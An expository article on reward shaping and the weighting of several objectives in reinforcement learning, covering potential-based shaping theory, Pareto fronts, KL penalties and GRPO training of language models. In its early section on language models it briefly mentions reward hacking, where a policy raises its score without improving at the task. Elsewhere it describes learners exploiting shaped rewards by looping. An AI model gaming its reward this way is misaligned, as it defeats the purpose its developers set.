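# Reward Shaping and the Weighting of Several Objectives in Reinforcement Learning

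## What a reward made of several terms asks a learner to do

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result with a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the system to collect more reward. Robotics and game playing were the early uses. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train large language models that have already learned to predict text.

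Designers rarely want just one thing. A warehouse robot should arrive soon and stay off the wet floor; a chatbot's answer should be right, but also short, safe and in the user's language. Designers usually score each of these separately, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. They also add terms for things they don't value in themselves, such as a small reward for moving closer to the goal, because those terms make learning faster. This second practice is called reward shaping, though people use the term loosely. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), for example, lists the reward for a correct answer among its "reward shaping components", although a correct answer is presumably the goal itself.

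So the sum can hold two quite different sorts of term, and nothing in the formula marks which is which.

### A robot and its charger

A robot on a grid of floor squares is looking for its charger. The *state* is everything the robot's next move may depend on, which here is the square it stands on. The *actions* are the four moves. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each state. The *reward* is 1 on reaching the charger and 0 at every other step. An *episode* is one run from start to charger.

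The *return* is the total reward over the episode, usually with a discount on later rewards. If $r_k$ is the reward that arrives after $k$ steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, then

$$G = \sum_k \gamma^k r_k .$$

The discount makes the robot hurry. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, shows that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ to a learner that needs 15 steps to reach it and $0.99^{17} = 0.84$ to one that needs 17. Because the floor or the policy may involve chance, training aims to maximize the *expected* return, the average over many episodes.

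Suppose the 15-step route crosses a wet square and the 17-step route goes around it. With the charger as the only reward, the wet route is worth 0.86 and the dry route 0.84. If the designer adds a penalty for stepping on the wet square, the size of that penalty determines which policy is best. A penalty of 0.05 makes the dry route better, but with a penalty of only 0.01 the robot should still take the wet one.

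### The same scheme for a language model

Language models fit this picture with most of it collapsed. A common treatment, which *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adopts, takes the prompt as the only state and the whole reply as the only action. The policy is then the model's probability distribution over responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that implementations usually set $\gamma = 1$, because one score covers the entire response and there is no principled reason to count its early words for less. (Lambert expects discounting to matter again for agents that take real steps in sequence, such as running code or browsing.)

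The scores come from automatic checks or from *reward models*, which are neural networks trained to imitate judgements of quality. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of training a reasoning model, describes both. For mathematics and code, a program compared the final answer with a known one or ran test cases. For general requests, DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of responses, and another for safety, on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure.

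Worry about reward hacking is also the main reason for the *KL penalty*. It charges the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the one that training started from:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}[R] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If a response is ten times as likely under $\pi$ as under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, its reward is reduced by $\beta \ln 10$, which is about 0.09 when $\beta = 0.04$.

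*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that staying close to the reference model almost always means giving up some reward, and that $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to justify a given departure. The same paper rewrites the penalty as part of the reward, so the KL penalty is one more weighted term in the sum, already present before the designer adds any others. The choice of $\beta$ varies widely. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) either held it constant or varied it during training to reach a target divergence, an early example of an adaptive weight. DeepSeek used 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and 0.001 for the first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it set the strength separately for each domain and reported that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

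What remains is the step from scores to a change in the model. The method that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ responses. Each gets a total reward $R_i$, and the algorithm turns that into an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

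GRPO computes a response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response gets the same advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) points out that a group contributes no signal if all its responses earn the same reward.

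GRPO is attractive because it needs less computation than PPO, the older algorithm it simplifies. PPO trains a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to estimate how well a response should be expected to do. GRPO uses the group's average reward as that estimate. *DeepSeekMath* samples 64 responses per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* samples 16. *DeepSeek-V3.2* changes the formula by subtracting the mean from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation. All three papers treat the KL penalty as a separate term in the training objective rather than as part of the advantage.

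### Adding the terms together

The advantage formula takes one number per response. A designer with several scores has to merge them somehow, and the standard way is the weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n .$$

From here on, each lowercase $r$ is one term of the reward for a single response. These terms can be combined into one number by taking a weighted sum, multiplying them or using the lowest. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it says that a single reward cannot represent correctness, format, fluency, safety and user preference together unless the designer reduces them to a weighted sum. The weighted sum is still the natural first thing to try, and it has a mathematical advantage.

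Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, explain the weights with a mine that yields several minerals. Each objective is the expected number of kilos of one mineral, each weight is that mineral's price per kilo, and the sum is the money the mine brings in. The mathematical advantage is that weighting passes straight through addition. Writing $\mathbf{r}_k$ for the list of rewards at step $k$ and $\mathbf{w}$ for the list of weights,

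$$\mathbf{w}\cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k \mathbf{r}_k\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_k)\Big].$$

Weighting each objective's return at the end gives the same total as weighting its rewards at each step. So once the weights are fixed, a problem with many objectives becomes an ordinary single-objective problem, and any standard algorithm will run on it.

Published weights are often round numbers with little explanation. *DeepSeek-R1* adds its accuracy and format rewards at equal weight. *ReasonXL* (2026), which trains models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish and French, gives 0.2 to using the right language and 0.1 to format in all four. On grade-school mathematics, *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* gives 2.0 for a correct answer and up to 1.7 for meeting all its other criteria, such as having tags in place, a number present and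 a non-empty reasoning block. A wrong answer that meets all the other criteria can therefore collect 1.7 out of a possible 3.7. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) is unusual in explaining its weights, which are chosen to ensure that a response with faithfully calibrated confidence always outscores one without.

The table shows how the weights affect the total reward for four invented responses to one programming question. Correctness is the share of test cases passed, and brevity runs from 0 (rambling) to 1 (terse). The last three columns give the total reward under three choices of weights, with the weight on correctness listed first and the highest total in bold.

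| Response | Correctness | Brevity | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | **0.91** | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.78 | **0.70** | 0.64 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.65 | **0.80** |
| D | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Each choice of weights has a different winner. The responses and their scores have not changed in the slightest.

Changing the weights can change which responses training encourages, not just which one ranks first. With equal weights, the rewards have a mean of 0.575 and a standard deviation of about 0.115, so the GRPO formula gives advantages of −0.22 for A, +1.09 for B, +0.65 for C and −1.53 for D. Training would push the model away from A, the only response that passes every test. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A's advantage rises to +1.23 and C's drops to −0.69. *GDPO* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison by training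 a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a correctness reward and a length reward, setting the weight on length at 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 in turn.

### Outcomes that nothing beats

Response D never has the highest total reward in that table, and no choice of positive weights would change this, because B is both more correct and briefer. In the general definition given by Roijers and colleagues, one policy *Pareto-dominates* another when it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates. On the front, no objective can improve without another getting worse.

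Suppose a team trains five models and measures each over many prompts:

| Training run | Accuracy | Brevity | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | No, run 3 dominates it |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Yes |

If these two measures are all that matter, the team can discard run 4 whatever its priorities are. To choose among the other four, the team must judge how much accuracy is worth how much brevity, which the definition of the front doesn't settle. Maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights always selects a point on the front, but some points on the front, including run 2, can't be selected with any weights.

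Strictly, this is the front among only five runs, and a sixth might dominate them all. This is roughly what people mean when they say that a new method "improves the Pareto frontier". *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives a clear example. In one of its comparisons, the starting model scores 66.6 with an average length of 1,139 tokens. Ordinary GRPO raises the score to 85.8 and the length to 2,374. The paper's own method, GR³, scores 85.9 at 1,377 tokens, so it dominates ordinary GRPO. It does not dominate the starting model, which has the shortest average length of the three.

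### Hints and objectives

Designers often include a reward term to help the learner rather than for its own sake, although the discussion of weights so far has assumed otherwise. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) distinguishes the true reward $\overline{R}$, which the finished policy should maximise, from the designed reward $\widehat{R}$, which someone builds to help the learner get there. An *objective* belongs in $\overline{R}$, while a *hint*, or shaping reward, appears only in $\widehat{R}$. With the hint included, any policy that is best under $\widehat{R}$ should also be best under $\overline{R}$.

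The penalty for the wet square is an objective because it is meant to change the best route. A bonus for moving closer to the charger is a hint, because closeness matters only as a way of arriving. But a hint can become an objective by accident. Suppose the robot receives 0.05 for each step closer and no penalty for steps away, and the episode runs until it arrives. Walking straight to the charger then returns about 1.55, while pacing back and forth forever returns about 2.5, so the best policy never charges the battery.

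The opposite mistake, treating a real objective as a hint, gets less attention. Some constructions, especially potential-based shaping, guarantee that a hint cannot change the best policy. If a designer puts a real objective into that form, the guarantee still holds, so the objective cannot affect which behaviour is best.

A term's name doesn't show whether it is an objective or only an aid to learning. *DeepSeek-R1* added a reward for the share of reasoning words in the target language, after an earlier model had mixed English and Chinese. The term slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the result more readable, which makes it an objective. Format rewards are harder to classify. In the same work, they serve to mark off the model's reasoning so that people can inspect it, which is a goal in its own right. Elsewhere, the tags may only help a program find the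 answer. The KL penalty is harder still, because hardly anyone wants closeness to an old model for its own sake, yet the penalty is meant to change the best policy, to guard against faults in the other scores. When setting weights, it is safest to count it as an objective, because it trades off against reward like one.

### The designer's decisions, in order

1. Decide for each term whether it is a hint or an objective. A useful question is whether a policy that already did everything else perfectly would be any worse for scoring badly on this term.
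2. Put the hints into a form that cannot change the best policy.
3. For the objectives, work out what exchange the weights amount to: how much correctness, for instance, the sum will give up for a given gain in brevity.
4. Check whether any fixed weights can produce the balance wanted, given the outcomes that are achievable.
5. Check that the training algorithm preserves the weights. GRPO rescales rewards before it uses them, and a weight on paper may not be the weight in effect.
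6. If fixed weights fail at step 4 or 5, choose a replacement. The candidates are a different rule for combining the scores, a limit on one of them (enforced by a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the policy breaks the limit), or weights that adapt as training goes on.
7. Test the replacement against fixed weights that have had just as much tuning.

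## Adding hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to keep a bicycle upright and then to ride it to a goal. To help with the second task, they gave a small reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. The rider learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on the part of each circle where it was heading towards the goal.

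The learning algorithm had worked correctly, since circling did increase the total reward, just as pacing back and forth did for the robot that received a bonus for each step closer to its charger. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short row of states with the goal at one end. Every move carries a penalty of 1, and the designer adds a hint of 3 for each move towards the goal, so a rider that goes forward and back gains a net reward of 1 per round trip.

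Suppose the designer also subtracts 3 from the reward for each move back. The round trip then has a total reward of -2, the same as without any hints.

### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this kind of bookkeeping into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*. On each step from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, the learner receives, on top of the task's own reward,

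$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor of the task itself. The theorem is that any policy which is optimal with the hints is also optimal without them, and the other way round. The potential can be any bounded function of the state, including a very silly one.

The proof takes a few lines. Add up the discounted hints along a path through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

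$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential in the middle of the path appears twice with the same power of $\gamma$, once added on arrival and once subtracted on departure, so these terms cancel (the sum *telescopes*). If the task goes on forever, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The learner doesn't choose where it starts, so the hints add the same constant to every policy's return and don't change the ranking of policies.

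Because this holds for every policy and not just the best one, a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return without hints also falls 0.1 short with them. Klassen notes that this is useful in practice because near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of lecture notes, credits Porteus with a similar theorem earlier, in 1975.

### What a loop earns

Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, have potentials −2 and −1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Next to B is a goal with potential zero, where the episode ends. A step from A to B adds $0.9\times(-1)+2 = +1.1$ to the reward, and the step back adds $0.9\times(-2)+1 = -0.8$.

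| Behaviour, starting from A | Hints received | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Go back and forth between A and B forever | +1.1, −0.8, +1.1, −0.8, … | 2.0 |
| Stand still in A forever | +0.2, +0.2, +0.2, … | 2.0 |
| Go to B and then to the goal | +1.1, +1.0 | 2.0 |

The total is always 2.0, which is $-\Phi(\mathrm{A})$.

With a discount, a loop can earn shaping reward, but the delay it causes cancels the gain. One lap from A to B and back earns 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3, or 0.38 once the second step is discounted. If the robot does a lap before heading for the goal, the remaining hints, worth 2.0, come two steps later and are worth only 1.62, so the total is still 2.0. People often claim, wrongly, that a loop earns no shaping reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, lists "loop immunity" among the theorem's guarantees, on the ground that the potential changes by exactly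 zero over any cycle. That reasoning is right when $\gamma = 1$, but not with a discount. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also points out that individual steps around a cycle may earn shaping reward, but no policy can raise its shaped return by looping.

A programmer who wrongly believes that the hints over a lap must sum to zero may drop the $\gamma$ and add $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward while the task still discounts. From A, the discounted hints then total 0 for standing still, about 0.53 for going back and forth, and 1.9 for going to the goal. The hints now favour some policies over others, and the theorem no longer applies.

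### Other kinds of hint

Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any other kind of added reward may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. So a designer who knows nothing about the task can be sure only of potential-based hints (and of harmless changes such as doubling all rewards). Other hints may still be harmless in some tasks.

A penalty can leave the best policy unchanged even if it is not potential-based. In the example of the robot and its charger, a penalty of 0.01 for stepping on the wet square is not potential-based, because the robot does not get the 0.01 back when it steps off. The wet route is still best, since before the penalty it is worth about 0.017 more than the dry one. However, the designer must know the map and the value of the charger to know this. If the charger were worth 0.25 instead of 1, the wet route's advantage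 would be about 0.004, and the same penalty would change the best policy.

The proof of the converse also relies on an assumption about how rich the task's transitions are, though *Reward Shaping* notes that Jenner and colleagues needed only weaker assumptions in 2022. Hints that don't follow the original formula can also be safe if they meet suitable conditions. Bahrpeyma describes one such form, by Forbes and colleagues, for tasks with episodes. The program can give the learner almost any bonus, such as one for exploring new places, as long as it takes back the full amount, adjusted for the discount, before the episode ends.

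### Finding a potential that helps

Any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but most don't help the learner. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, $V^*(s)$, which is the return the best policy can expect from that state. With $\Phi = V^*$, the task reward plus the hint averages zero for the best action and less than zero for every worse action, so the learner could find the best policy by looking a single step ahead. A designer who knew $V^*$ would have little need for learning, so in practice designers look for a rough estimate of it.

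Ng and colleagues tried two such estimates, which Klassen's slides set out in detail. In the first experiment a robot crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each move costs 1 and there is no discount. A move goes where the robot intended with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Since a step towards the goal gains about 0.8 of a square on average, they estimated the value of a state as

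$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{\text{distance to the goal in squares}}{0.8}.$$

On a 10 by 10 grid, for example, the start is 18 squares from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. They also tried half this potential to test the effect of a poorer estimate.

In the other experiment the robot had to pick up four flags in order on its way to the goal. They let the state record how many flags, $n$, the robot already had, and used

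$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where $t$ is a rough estimate of the number of steps to the goal. This treats the trip as five equal legs and assumes that the robot is halfway along the current one. A more finely tuned version served as a comparison. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that potentials like these can reduce learning time substantially. These are favourable cases, though. The grids had no walls, so counting squares gave very nearly the right answer.

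Why hints of this form speed up learning became clearer with Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Many algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*. The entry $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After each step, Q-learning moves the entry by a fraction of the error

$$\delta = r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

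Consider two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives potential-based hints. The other receives none, but each entry in its table starts higher by $\Phi(s)$. The hint adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the first learner's error. The second learner's higher entries add the same amount, because the next state's Q-value contributes $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the current state's contributes $-\Phi(s)$. The two tables therefore change by equal amounts at every step and always differ by $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that picks actions by comparing their Q-values, as nearly all rules do, behaves identically in both learners.

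So a potential is a first guess at the value of each state. Learning eventually corrects a bad guess, which is another way to see why the hints leave the best policy unchanged. For problems small enough for a table, Wiewiora advises initializing the table with the potential instead of adding hints. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending the result to neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

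### Endings, and potentials that change

The telescoped sum contains the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which goes to zero only if the task never ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can change the best policy when the task does end. In its example, the learner starts in a state with potential 0 and can enter either of two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1000. With hints, the first is worth $100 + 10\gamma$ and the second $1000\gamma$, so the learner should prefer the second, worse ending for any $\gamma$ above about 0.1.

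The fix is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The last hint is then $-\Phi(s)$, which cancels the potential accumulated during the episode. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last hint to zero instead. This fails because the learner then keeps the potential of the second-to-last state, and that state can also depend on the learner's actions.

Designers may also want to improve a potential while training is under way. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that they can, provided the hint at time $t$ is

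$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s).$$

The value added on arrival in a state is then the same value subtracted on leaving it, and the sum still reduces to $-\Phi_0(s_0)$. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result. Its potential comes from a model that judges images, and the method keeps refining that potential throughout training.

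Many algorithms store old steps and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma warns that the terms no longer cancel if the program updates the arrival potential of a stored step but leaves the departure potential as first recorded. Recomputing both with the current potential avoids that error. But the learner then faces a slightly different problem after each update, and the theorem doesn't show whether it can handle those changes.

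Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed using a changing potential to make any reward safe. The designer writes down any advice as a reward, such as +1 for every move to the right or down. A program then learns a potential whose changes reproduce the advice, starting from a potential of zero everywhere. The researchers believed that starting from zero guaranteed that the best policy would not change.

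In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), including Harutyunyan, showed that this method does not guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged. The learned potential depends on both the state and the action, so the hints from time $t$ on add up to $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, which varies with the action the learner is about to choose. Starting the potential at zero doesn't help for long, because the potential has changed by time $t$. Once the program has learned its potential perfectly, the hints equal the advice on average, so the learner is again training on the task reward plus an arbitrary bonus. The original experiments did not reveal the problem because they tested only good advice.

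Behboudian and colleagues worked out a correction that restores the best policy, but with it, good advice no longer sped up learning. They instead recommended a method that leaves the reward unchanged. It biases the learner's choice of actions towards the advice at the start of training, then fades the bias to zero. In their experiments with this method, the learner recovered from misleading advice and learned faster with useful advice.

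### The same best policy, learned sooner or later or never

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists two guarantees, loop immunity and convergence that is 5 to 50 times faster when rewards are rare. The theorem doesn't support any claim of a speed-up, because it compares policies by their returns, while learning speed depends on which states the learner visits early in training.

Even with a perfect potential, learning can be slow if the starting Q-values are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a Q-learner the true values as its potential on a 25 by 25 grid and varied only the starting Q-values. With all entries at 0.01, it learned quickly and reliably. With all entries at 1 or at −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. Under this potential, the right action yields 0 and the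 others yield less. If the entries start at 1, every action turns out worse than its estimate, so the learner has to try them all. If they start at −1, a mediocre action tried early can look better than the right one, which the learner hasn't tried yet.

They also show that potentials which vary smoothly must give some misleading hints. Let the potential be minus the distance to the charger, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A robot 200 steps away earns $0.99\times(-201)+200 = +1.01$ for a step in the wrong direction. A step in the right direction earns more, +2.99, but a learner that has only tried going backwards has little reason to change direction, because its reward is already positive. Adding a constant to the potential in every non-final state can fix this without changing the best policy, but it distorts the hint on the step that ends the episode.

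The most careful measurements come from *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026). The agent must cross a 9 by 9 grid to reach a goal in the far corner, and it sees only a patch of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares. A line of wall or lava with a single gap blocks the way, and stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used PPO to train agents without hints and with each of two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest open path. They scored each run by the area under its success curve, which has a maximum of 1 and is larger when the agent learns sooner or succeeds more often.

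| Obstacle and view | No hints | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In the lava task, the agent's main difficulty is finding the gap. The shortest path runs through the gap, and the potential based on that path helped a great deal. The straight line usually runs into the lava, and the potential based on it was no better than using none. In the wall task, the agent did well without help, so a potential could improve its performance only a little and, with the smaller view, could make it worse.

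As a control, they also rewarded straight-line progress toward the goal without penalizing retreat, much as Randløv and Alstrøm had done. None of those 20 runs learned the task. The agents went in loops, reproducing the old bicycle result.

Hints that satisfy the theorem can still lead an agent into danger more often during training. In the first 500,000 training steps with the larger view, 53.3% of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in lava, against 22.5% without hints. The potentials here are negative but count as zero when an episode ends, so stepping into lava gives a positive hint. Halfway to the goal that hint is about +0.5, while the best ordinary step gives about +0.12. Over a whole episode the hints add up to the same total whether the agent dies in lava or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent that hasn't yet reached the goal has no experience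 to learn this from. The extra deaths only slow down a simulated agent, but for a real robot they would be a reason to choose another potential.

The other finding remains unexplained. With the wall and the smaller view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned and spent their episodes going in loops, while all 10 runs without hints succeeded. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time collected more total reward before discounting than one that reached the goal, because a negative potential adds a small reward at every step. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that each such step gave a small penalty instead, 2 of 10 runs still failed. Ten runs per condition on two small maps, with one set of PPO settings, can't give precise failure rates, but they do show that a hint can make learning worse even if it leaves the best policy unchanged.

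### Hints for language models

In its basic form, GRPO gives each response a single total reward. If the potential is zero at the end of a response, the potential-based hints over the whole response add up to minus the potential of the prompt. All responses in a group answer the same prompt, so this sum is the same for each of them, and subtracting the group's mean removes any effect of the hints. A potential can help a language model only if training gives separate credit to steps within a response.

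*TACO* (2026) applies potential-based shaping to models that call outside tools. It checks a trial answer before and after a tool call, and uses the change in correctness as a reward. With $\gamma = 1$, this reward is exactly a difference in potential. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and the trial answers only approximate the value of a state, *TACO* offers the theorem as an argument for the form of the reward, not as a guarantee for the whole method.

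Changes in predicted length can also serve as hints. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains a model to predict length at every token, and contrasts hints based on these predictions with a direct length penalty, which changes the policy's objective. It recommends freezing the prediction model before using it as a potential, because the standard guarantee does not directly cover a potential that changes along with the policy. Devlin and Kudenko's version of the guarantee might cover such a potential, if the program kept the arrival and departure terms matched.

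Some other methods use the term "potential" but give up the cancellation. *SHAPE* (2026) builds on the theorem and estimates how promising a partial chain of reasoning is, but it applies a length-dependent discount factor to discourage verbose reasoning. The proof requires the same discount on the potential and the task reward. Where the discounts differ, a remainder is left at each step, and here that remainder is evidently intended, since it makes brevity one of the objectives.

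*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) goes further and states an invariance theorem for its own method. Its potential is a score for the quality of the model's thinking. The paper sets the prompt's potential to zero, so the hints over a complete response add up to the thinking score of the finished response. Grześ requires this final potential to be zero. Of two correct responses, the one with the better thinking score earns more. This may be desirable, but it changes which responses are best.

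Language models can also supply rewards for other learners. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) has a language model score each state between 0 and 1 and uses the score as a potential, so a bad score can slow the learner down but can't change its best policy. The paper notes that Text2Reward and Eureka, two well-known systems in which a language model writes the reward as a program, produce general step-by-step rewards without this protection. It sensibly recommends using the potential form or explaining why the task needs something else.

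*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its generated rewards are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. They include penalties for making no progress and omit the discount correction. The paper considers a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone less dangerous than a bonus at every step, which can give the agent a reason to prolong an episode. Even a one-time bonus can change which path is best.

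### Several objectives

Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues (2017) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that potential-based shaping leaves the true Pareto front unchanged, whether there is one learner or several learning together. For a single learner, this is because the hints for each objective add up to a constant that is the same for every policy. Each objective's return therefore shifts by the same amount for all policies, and any outcome that dominated another before still does.

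The theorem guarantees only that hints preserve the best policy for a reward the designer has already chosen. If that reward is a weighted sum of objectives, the hints preserve whatever policy is best under those weights, even if the weights were chosen badly. The size of the penalty on the wet square determines the robot's best route, with or without hints. The designer still has to decide how much it matters if the robot gets wet, because a potential can't determine that.

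## Working out what trade-off a set of weights states

Anyone with the formula for a weighted sum can work out its trade-offs before training starts. If the reward is $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, a policy that loses one unit of $r_1$ must gain $w_1/w_2$ units of $r_2$ to keep the same total reward. This ratio is the *exchange rate* between the two objectives, and only such ratios affect which policy is best.

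Suppose a self-driving car receives +1 for each kilometre, −100 for each crash and 0 for staying parked. If it crashes $c$ times per kilometre on average, a kilometre of driving is worth

$$1 - 100c,$$

which is zero when $c = 0.01$. The learner is therefore indifferent between staying parked and driving with one crash every 100 kilometres. With fewer crashes than that, driving is the better policy.

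A penalty a hundred times the size of the reward may look strict, but one crash per 100 kilometres is terrible driving. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) gives a rate of 1,432 crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the worst of any age group. That is one crash every 112,000 kilometres or so, and to put the indifference point there the designer would need a penalty of about 112,000. (The figures cover only crashes that police reported, so a reward that also penalizes small scrapes could reasonably use less.)

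### Units, frequency, delay and overlap

In practice the weights are rarely enough to give the exchange rate. The reader also needs the units. *CARLA* (2017), which introduced a driving simulator of that name, trained a car with a reward that pays at each step for whatever has changed since the last one:

| What changes | Payment |
|---|---|
| Progress towards the goal | +1000 per kilometre |
| Speed | +0.05 per km/h gained |
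| Collision damage | −0.00002 per unit |
| Share of the car over the sidewalk | −2 if it goes from none to all |
| Share of the car over the opposite lane | −2 if it goes from none to all |

A metre of progress earns a reward of 1, but the paper gives no unit for damage. If damage runs from 0 to 1, wrecking the car reduces the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. For a wreck to cancel a kilometre of progress, damage would have to reach 50 million. The paper suggests that its car seldom hit pedestrians because the penalty was large, so the damage values were probably large too, but the weight alone doesn't show that.

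The sidewalk term has a different problem, which is that it puts a real objective in the form of a potential-based hint. The term subtracts 2 from the reward when the car drives fully onto the sidewalk, adds 2 when it drives off again, and is zero while it drives along the sidewalk. Apart from a small effect of discounting, a trip that ends on the road therefore carries no sidewalk penalty, however much of the trip the car spent on the sidewalk.

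How often the agent receives each reward matters because the learner adds them all up. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world. The agent's goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. One participant chose −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each number is defensible on its own, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking. That earns 0.3 at most steps, while walking to the food risks −1 per step if thirst returns on the way.

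Sixteen of the 30 rewards failed to encode the task in at least some layouts. Booth and colleagues blame a habit of scoring how good each state is (83% of participants did this) without adding up the reward the agent would collect. The study used only one toy problem and a one-hour session, though the problem was also far simpler than driving.

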